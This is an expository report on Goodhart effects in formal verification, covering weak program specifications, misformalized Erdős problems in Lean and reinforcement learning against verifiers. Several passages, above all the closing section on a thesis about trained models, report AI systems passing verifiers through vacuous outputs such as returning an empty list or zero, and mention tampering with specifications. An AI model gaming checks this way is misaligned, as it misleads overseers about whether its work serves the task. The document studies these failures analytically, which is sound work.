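# Goodhart effects when tasks are reshaped to fit formal checkers

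## Formal checkers, specifications and Goodhart's law

A formal checker is a program or fixed procedure that accepts or rejects work by explicit rules, without taking the work's purpose into account. Proof assistants, for example, accept a mathematical argument written in a formal language only if every step follows by the rules of a logic. Program verifiers do the same for claims about how code behaves. The definition also covers rules that need no computer, such as a requirement that tests of aircraft software exercise every condition in the code, or that emergency department patients leave within four hours.

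Tasks seldom come in a form that a formal checker can take. Reshaping a task means restating it so that a checker can decide whether it has been done. The result is a specification, the precise statement against which the checker tests an artifact, such as a program, a proof or a patient's record. The purpose behind the specification is what the people who set the task wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

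A specification can leave out part of a task's purpose. If people or machines then work to satisfy the check, they can produce artifacts that pass without serving that purpose. This is a Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Experience in mathematics, programming, aviation, law and medicine can help show how often reshaping tasks to fit formal checkers leads to this effect, and under what conditions.

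### A program that sorts

Someone who wants a program to sort lists of numbers might specify that, for every input list, the output is in ascending order, meaning that no number is larger than any number after it. A programmer could then submit code with a proof that it meets this specification on every possible input. This guarantees much more than testing does, because tests cover only finitely many inputs, as Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*.

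A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list sorts nothing, but it still fully meets the specification. An empty list has no two numbers that could be in the wrong order, so the condition is vacuously true. The proof takes a line or two, and the verifier correctly accepts it.

The missing condition is that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements, each the same number of times. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), which verifies a sorting method in the proof assistant Rocq, defines a sorting algorithm as a function whose output, for every list, is sorted and is a permutation of that list.

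With both conditions in place, the empty list fails on every input except the empty one, for which it is the right answer. No other wrong output passes either, because each input has exactly one permitted output. The first item of an ascending arrangement has to be the smallest element of the input, the second has to be the smallest of what remains, and so on. For example, the numbers 3, 1, 2 have six arrangements, and only 1, 2, 3 is ascending. Copies have to be counted, because if the condition were only that every number in one list occurs somewhere in the other, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and pass.

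This is enough for anyone who only needs the right output, but it doesn't limit running time. A program that tries arrangements one after another until it finds an ascending one satisfies both conditions, but on twenty different numbers it may have to try about 2.4 billion billion of them, which many users would consider a failure. In formal methods, code is "correct" if it conforms to its specification. In ordinary use, according to Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), a bug is anything that makes someone say the program isn't working right, including slowness.

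The empty list has also passed a specification in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave large language models 10,868 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. One task, in the proof assistant Lean, was meant to be "sort this list and remove duplicates". The specification required the output to be sorted, and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model returned the empty list. The proof succeeded because "this number is in the output" and "this number occurs once in the output" are both false for every number when the output is empty, so the two sides of the "exactly when" agree. Any sorted selection of the input's numbers without repeats would pass for the same reason. The specification should have required separately that no number occurs twice in the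 output, instead of putting the count inside the equivalence.

A slip like this is easy to miss when reading a specification. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks code against conditions written beside it. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong". It required that everything in the result occur in both inputs and that nothing in the result repeat, but an empty list always meets both conditions. Changing one symbol, from "if" to "if and only if", fixed this by also requiring everything the inputs share to appear in the result.

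An automatic test found the flaw that the reviewers had missed. It takes an input with a known correct output, corrupts the output, and checks whether the specification still accepts it. In the sorting example, the test might change 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, which the ascending-order specification would accept. The method is limited by the quality of its examples, though, and somebody has to know which outputs are correct. Lahiri considers the user the only authority on that.

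Sometimes even the user has not decided what the program should do. In Lahiri's example, a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing both, which gives 1, 3, 4. Writing a formal specification forces a choice, and this is a benefit of reshaping the task even if nobody runs the verifier.

Other omissions occur because the desired property is hard to state or prove. Several people have published verified versions of leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Users want the text to line up on the screen, but the proofs establish that it has the right length, on some definition of length. Text containing certain letters with accents or other marks can have the right length and still not line up. Computer Things gives reasons why nobody proved the stronger property. The core Unicode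 standard, which governs such characters, runs to 1,243 pages, and it is unclear how to write "people will see this as aligned" in mathematics. A specification may therefore contain the property that was feasible to state and prove instead of the one users want. For leftpad, that property is a fair stand-in most of the time.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each bank chose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown looked worst for the measure the bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon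 it for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists the conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's remark had less theory behind it than its later fame suggests. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls it as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He gives two reasons why statistical regularities fail once they are used as targets. People change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities who set it like to show that it has been met, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The second reason is easy to forget with formal checkers, but the people who commission a check may be just as pleased by a pass as the people who submit the work.

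Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social programmes, and arguably did so first. Campbell's law is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his cases was a teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the test. They argued, in effect, that they had met the specification, because everyone had agreed to define the goal as a better test score.

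The popular wording of Goodhart's law came later. Keith Hoskin wrote in 1996 that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, citing Hoskin, put it in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Most people now know this sentence as Goodhart's law, though it is broader than what Goodhart said in Sydney.

None of the three had proofs in mind, and a proof is not a statistical regularity. If a verifier works, every program that passes meets its specification. The statistical regularity is that programs which meet the specification are usually the programs people wanted. That held among programs written by people who were trying to sort, but it has not been proved and can collapse like any other regularity.

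### The gap between passing and serving the purpose

Let S(x) mean that the checker accepts an artifact x, and let U(x) mean that x serves the purpose. The gap is every x for which S(x) holds and U(x) does not. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) similarly describes the programs that satisfy a specification as a set that should include all those the user intends and may include many others. It adds that the user's written description will probably not help to find these others, because a wish that the user had put into words would most likely be in the specification already.

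An artifact can also serve its purpose but fail the check. Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs, and a good program without an acceptable proof does not pass. This wastes good work, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the work that does pass.

The number of possible programs that meet the specification but fail its purpose matters less than how often people submit one. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each submit a sorting program under the ascending-order specification, and all of them are trying to sort. Of their programs, 900 are right, 80 produce lists that are out of order, and 20 lose some elements but keep the rest in order. The checker rejects the 80 and accepts the other 920. Since 900 of those (about 98%) serve the purpose, a buyer could reasonably treat a pass as a sign of a good program.

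If people are now paid for every accepted program, some look for the easiest way to pass and submit the empty-list program, while the rest work as before and make errors at the same rates.

| Submitters looking for the cheapest pass (invented figures) | Accepted, of 1,000 | Accepted and useful | Useful share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 900 | 98% |
| 10% | 928 | 810 | 87% |
| 70% | 976 | 270 | 28% |
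| All | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

If q is the fraction of submissions designed to pass with the least effort, the useful share is 0.90(1 − q) divided by 0.92(1 − q) + q. The checker makes no mistake in any row, and S and U stay the same. Only the mix of submissions changes. As q grows, the acceptance rate rises and the useful share falls, so a manager who watched only the passes would think that results were improving.

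With the same-elements condition added, the 20 lossy programs and all the empty lists fail, and anyone who still wants the money has to submit something that sorts. Optimization pressure, meaning how hard a person, organization or machine searches for something that passes, does no harm and may even help when everything that passes also serves the purpose.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal directly, so they permit every state that scores above some threshold on a metric. A formal checker is a simple case of this, with a metric that is either pass or fail. The paper distinguishes four variants of the effect, and this report adds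 the checker examples.

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for whatever error separates the score from the goal. A team that keeps whichever of 500 candidate programs passes the most tests will tend to get one whose faults lie where the tests don't look.
- Extremal: optimization pushes into territory where the old relationship no longer holds. Ascending output was a good sign among programs that people wrote by hand, and a machine that searches through all short programs soon arrives at the empty list.
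- Causal: the regulator acts on the metric, or on something connected with it, and breaks the link to the goal. A company sees that verified modules have few bugs, mostly because its careful teams are the ones who verify, and it has a tool attach easy specifications to everyone's code. The number of verified modules goes up and the care taken stays where it was.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the metric. A contractor paid per verified program delivers a thousand that return the empty list.

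The variants often occur together, and a paid contractor using a search program would produce two of them at once. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure. An exam score or a measure of the money supply will always be inexact, but a formal checker's specification can be exact, and Goodhart's law does not apply when it is. The two-condition specification of sorting, for example, captures the right output exactly, though few purposes are as easy to write down.

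### Weak specifications, Goodhart effects and faulty checkers

An artifact can pass a formal checker and still be useless for several reasons, which people tend to conflate. The simplest is an incomplete specification. Leftpad, for example, misplaces some unusual letters because the property proved was slightly weaker than the one users had in mind, though no one was looking for a loophole. Misformalization, where the formal statement does not match the intended meaning of the informal one, can also be an honest mistake, as it was with some restated problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

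Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source, and judged that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had been badly translated from one formal language to another. They write that these were still valid tasks, "just different tasks than originally intended".

A Goodhart effect requires both an incomplete specification and pressure that drives artifacts into the gap. The payment scheme in the invented example has both. The model that returned an empty list for "sort and remove duplicates" is harder to classify. Bursuc and colleagues present it as a model exploiting an incomplete specification, yet they write that models in similar Dafny cases were "correctly giving trivial solutions". The model had several attempts, guided by the checker's error messages, which is a kind of pressure. But the standard set-up gave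 it the formal statement without a description in ordinary language, so the empty list was a correct answer to the only task it had. One artifact can't show whether a Goodhart effect occurred. Better evidence would be that passes land in the gap more often as the pressure to pass increases, as they do down the rows of the table. Economists have a related theory that effort moves toward the tasks that are measured.

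A faulty checker is a different problem, because it can pass an artifact that does not even meet the specification. In July 2026, Lean's developers announced and repaired a fault in its core program that could lead it to accept a proof of a false theorem. According to Computer Things, such bugs are far rarer than other failures of verified code. A more ordinary mistake is to leave in a command, found in most provers, that tells the software to treat a statement as true for the time being. If the settings allow the command, an unproved program can then appear to have passed.

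Faulty checkers and weak specifications also need different remedies. Running a second checker that other people wrote independently helps with a faulty checker, since the two are unlikely to share every bug. It doesn't help with a weak specification. Both checkers will correctly accept the empty-list program because it satisfies the ascending-order condition.

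## Open mathematics problems restated for a proof assistant

In mathematics, the specification is a theorem statement, and the artifact checked against it is a proof. Lean can verify the proof even if the formal statement differs from the intended question. With a famous theorem, people tend to notice such a mismatch, because a one-line proof of a difficult result, or a disproof of one known to be true, makes them look again. Mismatches are harder to notice in open problems, because nobody knows the answer or how long the proof should be.

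Most of the well-documented cases involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of questions in papers written over decades. Since 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website, which now lists more than a thousand. Erdős's wording was sometimes unclear, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026) Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each problem. Many problems had therefore already been restated once before anyone translated them for a computer.

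Formal Conjectures, an open collection that Google DeepMind released in May 2025, restates mathematics problems in Lean. Contributors write each problem as a Lean theorem, with the ordinary-language version above it as a comment and the word "sorry" in place of the proof. A solver has to replace "sorry" with a proof that Lean accepts. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection, reports 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Nearly half of the statements come from Erdős's problems. AI provers can work through the list without a mathematician checking their proofs, because Lean rejects invalid ones. But Lean ignores the comments, so it doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the ordinary-language version.

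Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need extra care. Suppose a contributor writes "1/2 × 2 = sorry" and leaves the solver to fill in the number. The answer is 1 if the numbers are fractions, but 0 if they are natural numbers, because Lean rounds natural-number division down and so evaluates 1/2 as 0. If the contributor hasn't specified the kind of number, the solver's answer determines which question was asked. The collection's current format therefore fixes the kind of number in advance. However, no format can prevent empty answers. A solver asked for the smallest number with some property could reply "the smallest number with that property", and Lean would accept it, so a person still has to judge whether the answer is useful.

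### Problem 124 and the missing hypothesis

Problem 124 starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, and a list of the powers of each. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the lists begin 1, 3, 9, 27; 1, 4, 16, 64; and 1, 7, 49, 343. The question is, roughly, whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from the lists, with each entry used at most once. Powers of large bases are too sparse for this, so the problem includes the condition that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

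Erdős posed the problem in three papers. The first, written in 1996 with Burr, Graham and Li, removes the 1 and possibly some later powers from the start of each list. The bases then must not all share a common factor, or every sum would be a multiple of it. In two collections of problems published in 1997, Erdős omitted this condition and kept the 1s.

With the 1s in place, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Under this criterion, if all the entries are listed in ascending order, repeats included, and each is at most one more than the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. This works because if the entries so far can produce every number up to their total T, and the next entry x is at most T + 1, then adding x produces every number up to T + x.

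The merged lists meet the criterion. Let x be the next entry. By the geometric series formula, the powers of each base d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1. So x is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries, which completes the proof. For 3, 4 and 7 the list runs 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and every entry meets the criterion easily. Without the 1s, the argument fails at the first step because the first entry, 3, is already too big.

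In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version of Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI from the company Harmonic. Within hours it had produced a proof in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion that Anh Nguyễn started on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked that, before anyone celebrated, somebody who cared about Erdős's problems confirm that the Lean statement was right and somebody find out whether the literature already contained a solution.

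Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place, but that it was the easier of two versions and about as hard as a competition problem. The proof did not appear to bear on the harder version from 1996. The problem had been open for thirty years, but that did not mean people had been working on it all that time. Bloom, for one, had put it on the site and moved on. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem and that the 1996 question was still open.

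The Lean statement also added a hypothesis that nobody had intended, which could have made the problem easier still. *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not rely on this hypothesis, so the proof also covers the statement without it. The error that mattered was the condition already missing from Erdős's 1997 text, so comparing the Lean statement with that text would not have exposed it.

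Erdős's intent is also not entirely clear. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the hard version in mind and misstated it in the two later collections. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant to ask the easy version.

### Where the meaning changes

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three levels, according to where the error enters. At the translation level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the Lean translation is wrong. At the underspecified level, the informal statement is accurate but leaves out details that a specialist would fill in. At the source level, the informal statement is not what its author intended. By the time of the paper, contributors had corrected 291 misformalizations.

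| Level | Type of error | Corrected cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic: Lean parses the text in an unexpected way | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| Translation | Semantic: Lean's numbers or operators differ from the usual ones | 103 | A bound that fails only at the number 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation: a wrong quantifier or connective, or a lost hypothesis | 140 | A claim about one fixed set of vertices where the source asks for some graph |
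| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | "For all N" where the source meant all large N |
| Source | Reporting: the statement changed as people repeated it | 15 | "Exactly" for "at most" |
| Source | Mathematical: the original is wrong | 1 | A missing upper bound in problem 728 |

About 87% of these are translation errors. Many come from small cases that mathematicians skip by habit. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. In Lean a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

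Errors in the source can be just as small. Problem 918 concerns colouring infinite graphs, which are networks of points with lines joining some of them, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The goal is to find a very large graph that needs many colours although its smaller subgraphs need few. In one of the two original papers, the smaller subgraphs must need at most a certain infinite number of colours. The other omits "at most", so it requires exactly that number. No graph can meet this stricter wording, because deleting all the lines leaves a subgraph that needs only one colour. Commenters on Bloom's site noticed this. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, found another trivial solution to the version in which a subgraph must keep every line between its points.

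Only 16 of the 291 cases are at the source level, but the count includes only errors that somebody has found, and source-level errors are harder to find. A Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing much graph theory, but it takes a specialist or a suspiciously easy proof to reveal that Erdős wrote down the wrong question.

### Why provers find the faulty statements

DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. This suggests that a machine-checked answer to an open conjecture, before anyone has examined it, is more likely to reveal a mistake in the formal statement than to be a discovery.

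The intended problems are mostly hard and misstated versions are often easy, so a search through hundreds of statements will tend to solve the misstated ones, even if AlphaProof isn't looking for loopholes. This is close to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, since selecting for success also selects for errors in the statements.

The project released a fixed set of 100 statements, drawn at random from those that were not open conjectures, then audited it and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven were slightly different problems of equal or greater difficulty, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. Separately, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a prover on all 353 of Erdős's open problems that then had Lean versions, and it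 solved nine. If the audit's rates held for those 353 statements, about 11 would be too weak and 14 unprovable, and a system that may also submit disproofs could settle many of the unprovable ones. Roughly 25 statements might therefore be easier to settle than the problems they were meant to state, compared with the nine the prover solved. The real rates among open problems may be quite different, but when a prover solves so few problems, even a small share of faulty statements can account for much of its success.

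The project concluded that the errors found in the audit had minimal impact on its results. This seems right, because the best systems prove about two thirds of the statements in that test, so three weak ones hardly change the score. Such errors matter more on a list where almost every problem resists solution.

Because provers often expose bad statements, the project uses them to clean up the collection. Reviewers run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them, and return a statement for revision if a proof exposes an error. Contributors also state and prove small facts that should hold if a new definition is right. Such tests and basic lemmas make up 36% of the collection. They work best for catching mistakes in a definition's edge cases, such as the odd coefficients. If the definitions are right but the question is wrong, only a prover or a careful reader is likely to find the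 error.

### Three meanings of density

Tsoukalas and colleagues built their prover, AlphaProof Nexus, from a language model that drafts proofs, revises them in response to Lean's error messages and can call AlphaProof. The user marks the parts of the file that the system may edit, and a validator checks that the theorem has not changed. These checks can't detect a Lean statement that misstates the original conjecture, so experts on the team compared the two after each success.

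Two of the problems depended on the meaning of "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit of its share of the numbers from 1 to N as N grows. Some sets have no natural density because this share never converges. Lower and upper density always exist, and are roughly the lowest and highest values the share keeps returning to.

Problem 125 on Bloom's site concerns the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set have positive density. The Lean version first used natural density, and the prover settled it. But a "no" to that version might mean only that the natural density does not exist. The statement's maintainers changed it to lower density, and the prover then showed that the lower density is zero. This result is more informative because it implies that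 any natural density must also be zero.

Problem 741(i) takes a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether A can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. After the prover solved a version that used natural density, the statement's maintainers changed it to upper density, and the prover solved it again. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives the status of three readings of the same English sentence. The prover disproved the claim for natural density and proved it for upper density, and the claim for lower density is still open.

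Adamczewski and Bloom also count the nine successes again, by problem. The nine statements come from seven of Erdős's problems, because some problems have several parts. The prover unambiguously resolved four of the seven, and problem 741 now counts as solved too. Problems 12 and 138 remain open, because the prover settled only two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138 that Erdős had also posed. The experts who checked the nine statements may still have been right about all of them, since a Lean statement can faithfully capture one part or variant of a problem without capturing the problem as people usually think of it.

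The mathematician Ben Green's question about whether two families of functions on a group are the same went through a similar correction. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that the challenge was about complex-valued ones. The prover could not solve that version directly. A numerical search found a candidate counterexample, the researchers wrote it into Lean, and the prover confirmed that it disproves the intended claim. Green was available to say which version he meant, which is no longer possible for Erdős's problems because Erdős died in 1996.

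For 492 open questions about integer sequences, the team had a language model write the Lean statements and required the prover to pass some "test lemmas" before it tried each question. These lemmas check that the formal definition produces the first few terms of the published sequence. If a definition starts counting in the wrong place, the terms will usually be wrong and the test will fail. The lemmas don't check whether the question about the sequence is the right one, so people reviewed the proofs by hand. They judged that 44 of the proved conjectures had correct Lean statements and no earlier proof.

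### The same gap in ordinary prose

All of this can happen without Lean. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, an AI research agent, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and the team used no formal checker. An AI verifier that also worked in prose narrowed the answers to 212, which human mathematicians then judged.

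Of 212 proposed solutions to Erdős problems, 12 were set aside as ambiguous and the other 200 were graded. 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid arguments about a different reading of the problem, often a trivial one. For nine of the 13, the literature already contained a solution.

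A perfect checker that graded each answer against Aletheia's own reading of the problem would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and passed the 63. Only 13 of those 63, about one in five, answered the intended question. Separating them from the other 50 took the human graders far more work than these counts suggest. Their count of meaningful answers started substantially higher and kept falling as they checked what the problems meant and what earlier papers contained.

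Most of the misreadings occurred because Aletheia had not been given the explanation, on Bloom's site, of its conventions for terms with several accepted meanings. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with difficulties like these, but that seems too strong for misread conventions. Whoever writes a Lean statement beforehand has to specify which kind of "convolution" or "completeness" is meant, and the prover cannot then switch to an easier one. The writer can still choose the wrong meaning, but another mathematician can check that choice before the prover starts.

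Problem 75 supports their point better. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that Bloom's site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős's own formulation in that paper was flawed, and an accurate translation into Lean would have preserved the flaw.

### Catching drift in automatic translation

Expert review is slow, and AI tools now help to write most new submissions to Formal Conjectures. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested ways to detect translations whose meaning has drifted from the source. They assembled 2,183 pairs of ordinary-language and Lean statements, labeled to show which had drifted and how. In a typical drifted pair, the translation had two quantifiers in the wrong order or lacked a hypothesis.

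The simplest test, whether Lean accepts the statement, detected 41.2% of the drifted statements. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3%. Mohammad and Sheikh's method detected 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful statements.

The method treats two statements as having the same meaning if each implies the other. A language model generates smaller claims from the original sentence, some that should follow from it and some that should not. The method then tests which of them follow from the Lean version. For example, if the original is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, it should follow that 100 is such a sum. If the translation covers only "sufficiently large" even numbers, the claim about 100 no longer follows, and the method has found a mismatch.

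The percentages measure how often each test detects drift, not how often translations drift. In an invented example where 100 of 1,000 translations have drifted, the simplest test would miss about 59 of them, the judge 37 and the new method 10. The new method would also reject 27 good translations. Ten undetected errors in a thousand may be fine for a textbook, but they are a noticeable share of the apparent successes on a list of open problems where provers succeed only two or three times in a hundred.

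Mohammad and Sheikh also used their score to choose among several candidate translations. This cut the rate of drifted output by 47%, but it also made the score a target, because keeping the highest-scoring candidate favours both faithful translations and those with errors the score cannot detect. They identify one such kind of error, in which the translation follows a different convention from the source but every smaller claim still comes out the same, and propose a separate test for it.

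### Statements fixed in advance

Someone who wants an AI-written proof of a result might, knowingly or not, adjust the formal statement until it can be proved. Using a statement that other people have already published rules this out. When Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved one of Erdős's conjectures in 2025, ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the Lean proof, thousands of lines in a language that neither of them knew. *Erdos 707* (2025), a forum discussion that Junyan Xu opened, notes that the conjecture was already in Formal Conjectures. Readers therefore had an independent statement to compare with the theorem, but that statement was wrong.

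The conjecture concerns Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same difference. Erdős thought that every finite Sidon set could be enlarged to a finite "perfect difference set", in which every nonzero remainder on division by some number v occurs exactly once as a difference. Alexeev traced the fault to v = 0, a case that Lean allows but no mathematician would have had in mind. Numbers never wrap around when v is 0, so the enlarged set can be infinite. Any finite Sidon set can then be extended by going through the differences it still lacks and, for each one, adding a pair of numbers with that difference, far enough out that no difference is repeated. Allowing v = 0 therefore makes the false conjecture true. Settling a statement in advance prevents people from adjusting it to suit a proof, but it doesn't make the statement correct.

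Restating open problems for a proof assistant has since worked well for the Jacobian conjecture. Under the conjecture, a polynomial function from a space to itself has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of first derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Formal Conjectures already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof that this statement is false confirmed that the counterexample refutes the intended claim. This case was less demanding than some because the counterexample is an explicit formula that people can also check directly.

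Later results depended more on the formal statement. Alpöge constructed a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, settling the Hopf problem, and Alexeev published a Lean proof of the collection's statement. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. Its Lean version used the collection's statement, changing only details such as notation and imports. The official Millennium Prize problem lists four alternatives, and the result establishes the two that allow an outside force. Someone interested mainly in fluids without an outside force might still want more, but the official statement included the forced case long before there was a proof.

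In Adamczewski and Bloom's test for AI systems, a person who knows the subject settles what each problem means before any system starts work. Bloom selected the most interesting and difficult of Erdős's open problems, which gave 68 Lean conjectures. Most of the statements came from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that an automatic system had translated. Where a problem contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually but not always the hardest. A program called Comparator enforces these choices by accepting a proof only if it proves the identical statement without changing any definition the statement depends on. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the test, reported at the end of October that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems since August.

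### Questions that came out clearer

Failed translations have also improved the questions. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that it needed more conditions. If k is 3, the power is 1, so a value qualifies only if no prime divides it. Only 1 and −1 meet that condition, and a cubic polynomial takes those values only finitely often. For other polynomials, some prime raised to the power k − 2 might divide every value, and then no value could qualify. The revised problem excludes those polynomials and requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. A specialist would probably have assumed most of these conditions, but the problem now states them.

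Problem 728 needed a larger repair. The task was to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b had to exceed a fixed fraction of n, and a + b had to exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. As written, the problem has a trivial solution. If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical and a + b exceeds n by n, which is enough once n is large. The users of Bloom's site worked out what Erdős had probably wanted and added an upper limit, also a multiple of log n, on how far a + b may exceed n. This limit rules out the trivial solution when n is large.

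In January 2026 an AI system solved the repaired version more or less on its own. The mathematician Terence Tao called this a milestone and said the solution met the spirit of the problem, as reconstructed by the site's community. The argument was close to earlier work by Carl Pomerance, who soon showed that the older methods also solved the problem. The AI's solution was still the first to address the problem explicitly, which Tao attributed partly to the poor wording of the original.

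## Language models trained to write programs that a verifier accepts

A prover searching a list of Erdős's problems tends to settle the misstated ones because they are easier. When a language model is trained against a verifier, each accepted program also changes the model, making similar programs more likely. If a useless program satisfies a weak specification, the model can learn to write more programs like it.

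### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs a language model, a set of tasks and a checker. A Dafny task is a specification with a blank for the code. The model writes several attempts at each task, often eight, and a script inserts each attempt into the blank and runs the verifier. In the simplest version, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if it verifies and 0 otherwise.

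The training algorithm then compares the attempts. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted program scores about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the accepted programs more likely and the rejected ones less likely, then moves on to the next task. Nobody has to read the programs, so the loop can run many thousands of times.

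The model learns nothing from a group if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, because every score is then zero. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is a half, but only 8% when p is one in a hundred. Most of the learning therefore comes from tasks that the model sometimes solves. For a model that is bad at proofs, many of these will be tasks that a trivial program can pass.

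### Returning zero

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) applied this method to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks came from the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. They were originally programming-contest problems in ordinary language, which language models translated into Dafny. Tan used 618 for training and held out 265 for evaluation. Each prompt contained both the formal specification and the ordinary-language description.

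A program that verified received a reward of 1, and one that compiled but did not verify received 0.1, so that the model had something to learn from early on. Programs that changed the specification or made Dafny skip part of the proof received nothing. The average reward on the held-out tasks was 2.2% before training and peaked at 58.1% after 430 training steps. Some of that reward came from programs that only compiled, but at least 53% of the programs must have verified to produce that average.

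Tan then looked at the answers that the training software had logged at each checkpoint for five held-out tasks. In one, Cowbell Packing, the program takes two whole numbers and a list and returns a number. The specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program set it to 0. Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function, a × b − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal that function's value. The model's program called the helper function and returned its value.

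Tan calls this specification hacking, which means passing the verifier by exploiting a weak specification instead of doing the intended task. It differs from tampering, which the thesis measures with a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that altered the specification or switched off part of the proof. A program that just returns 0 does neither, so it would count as an honest success under that measure.

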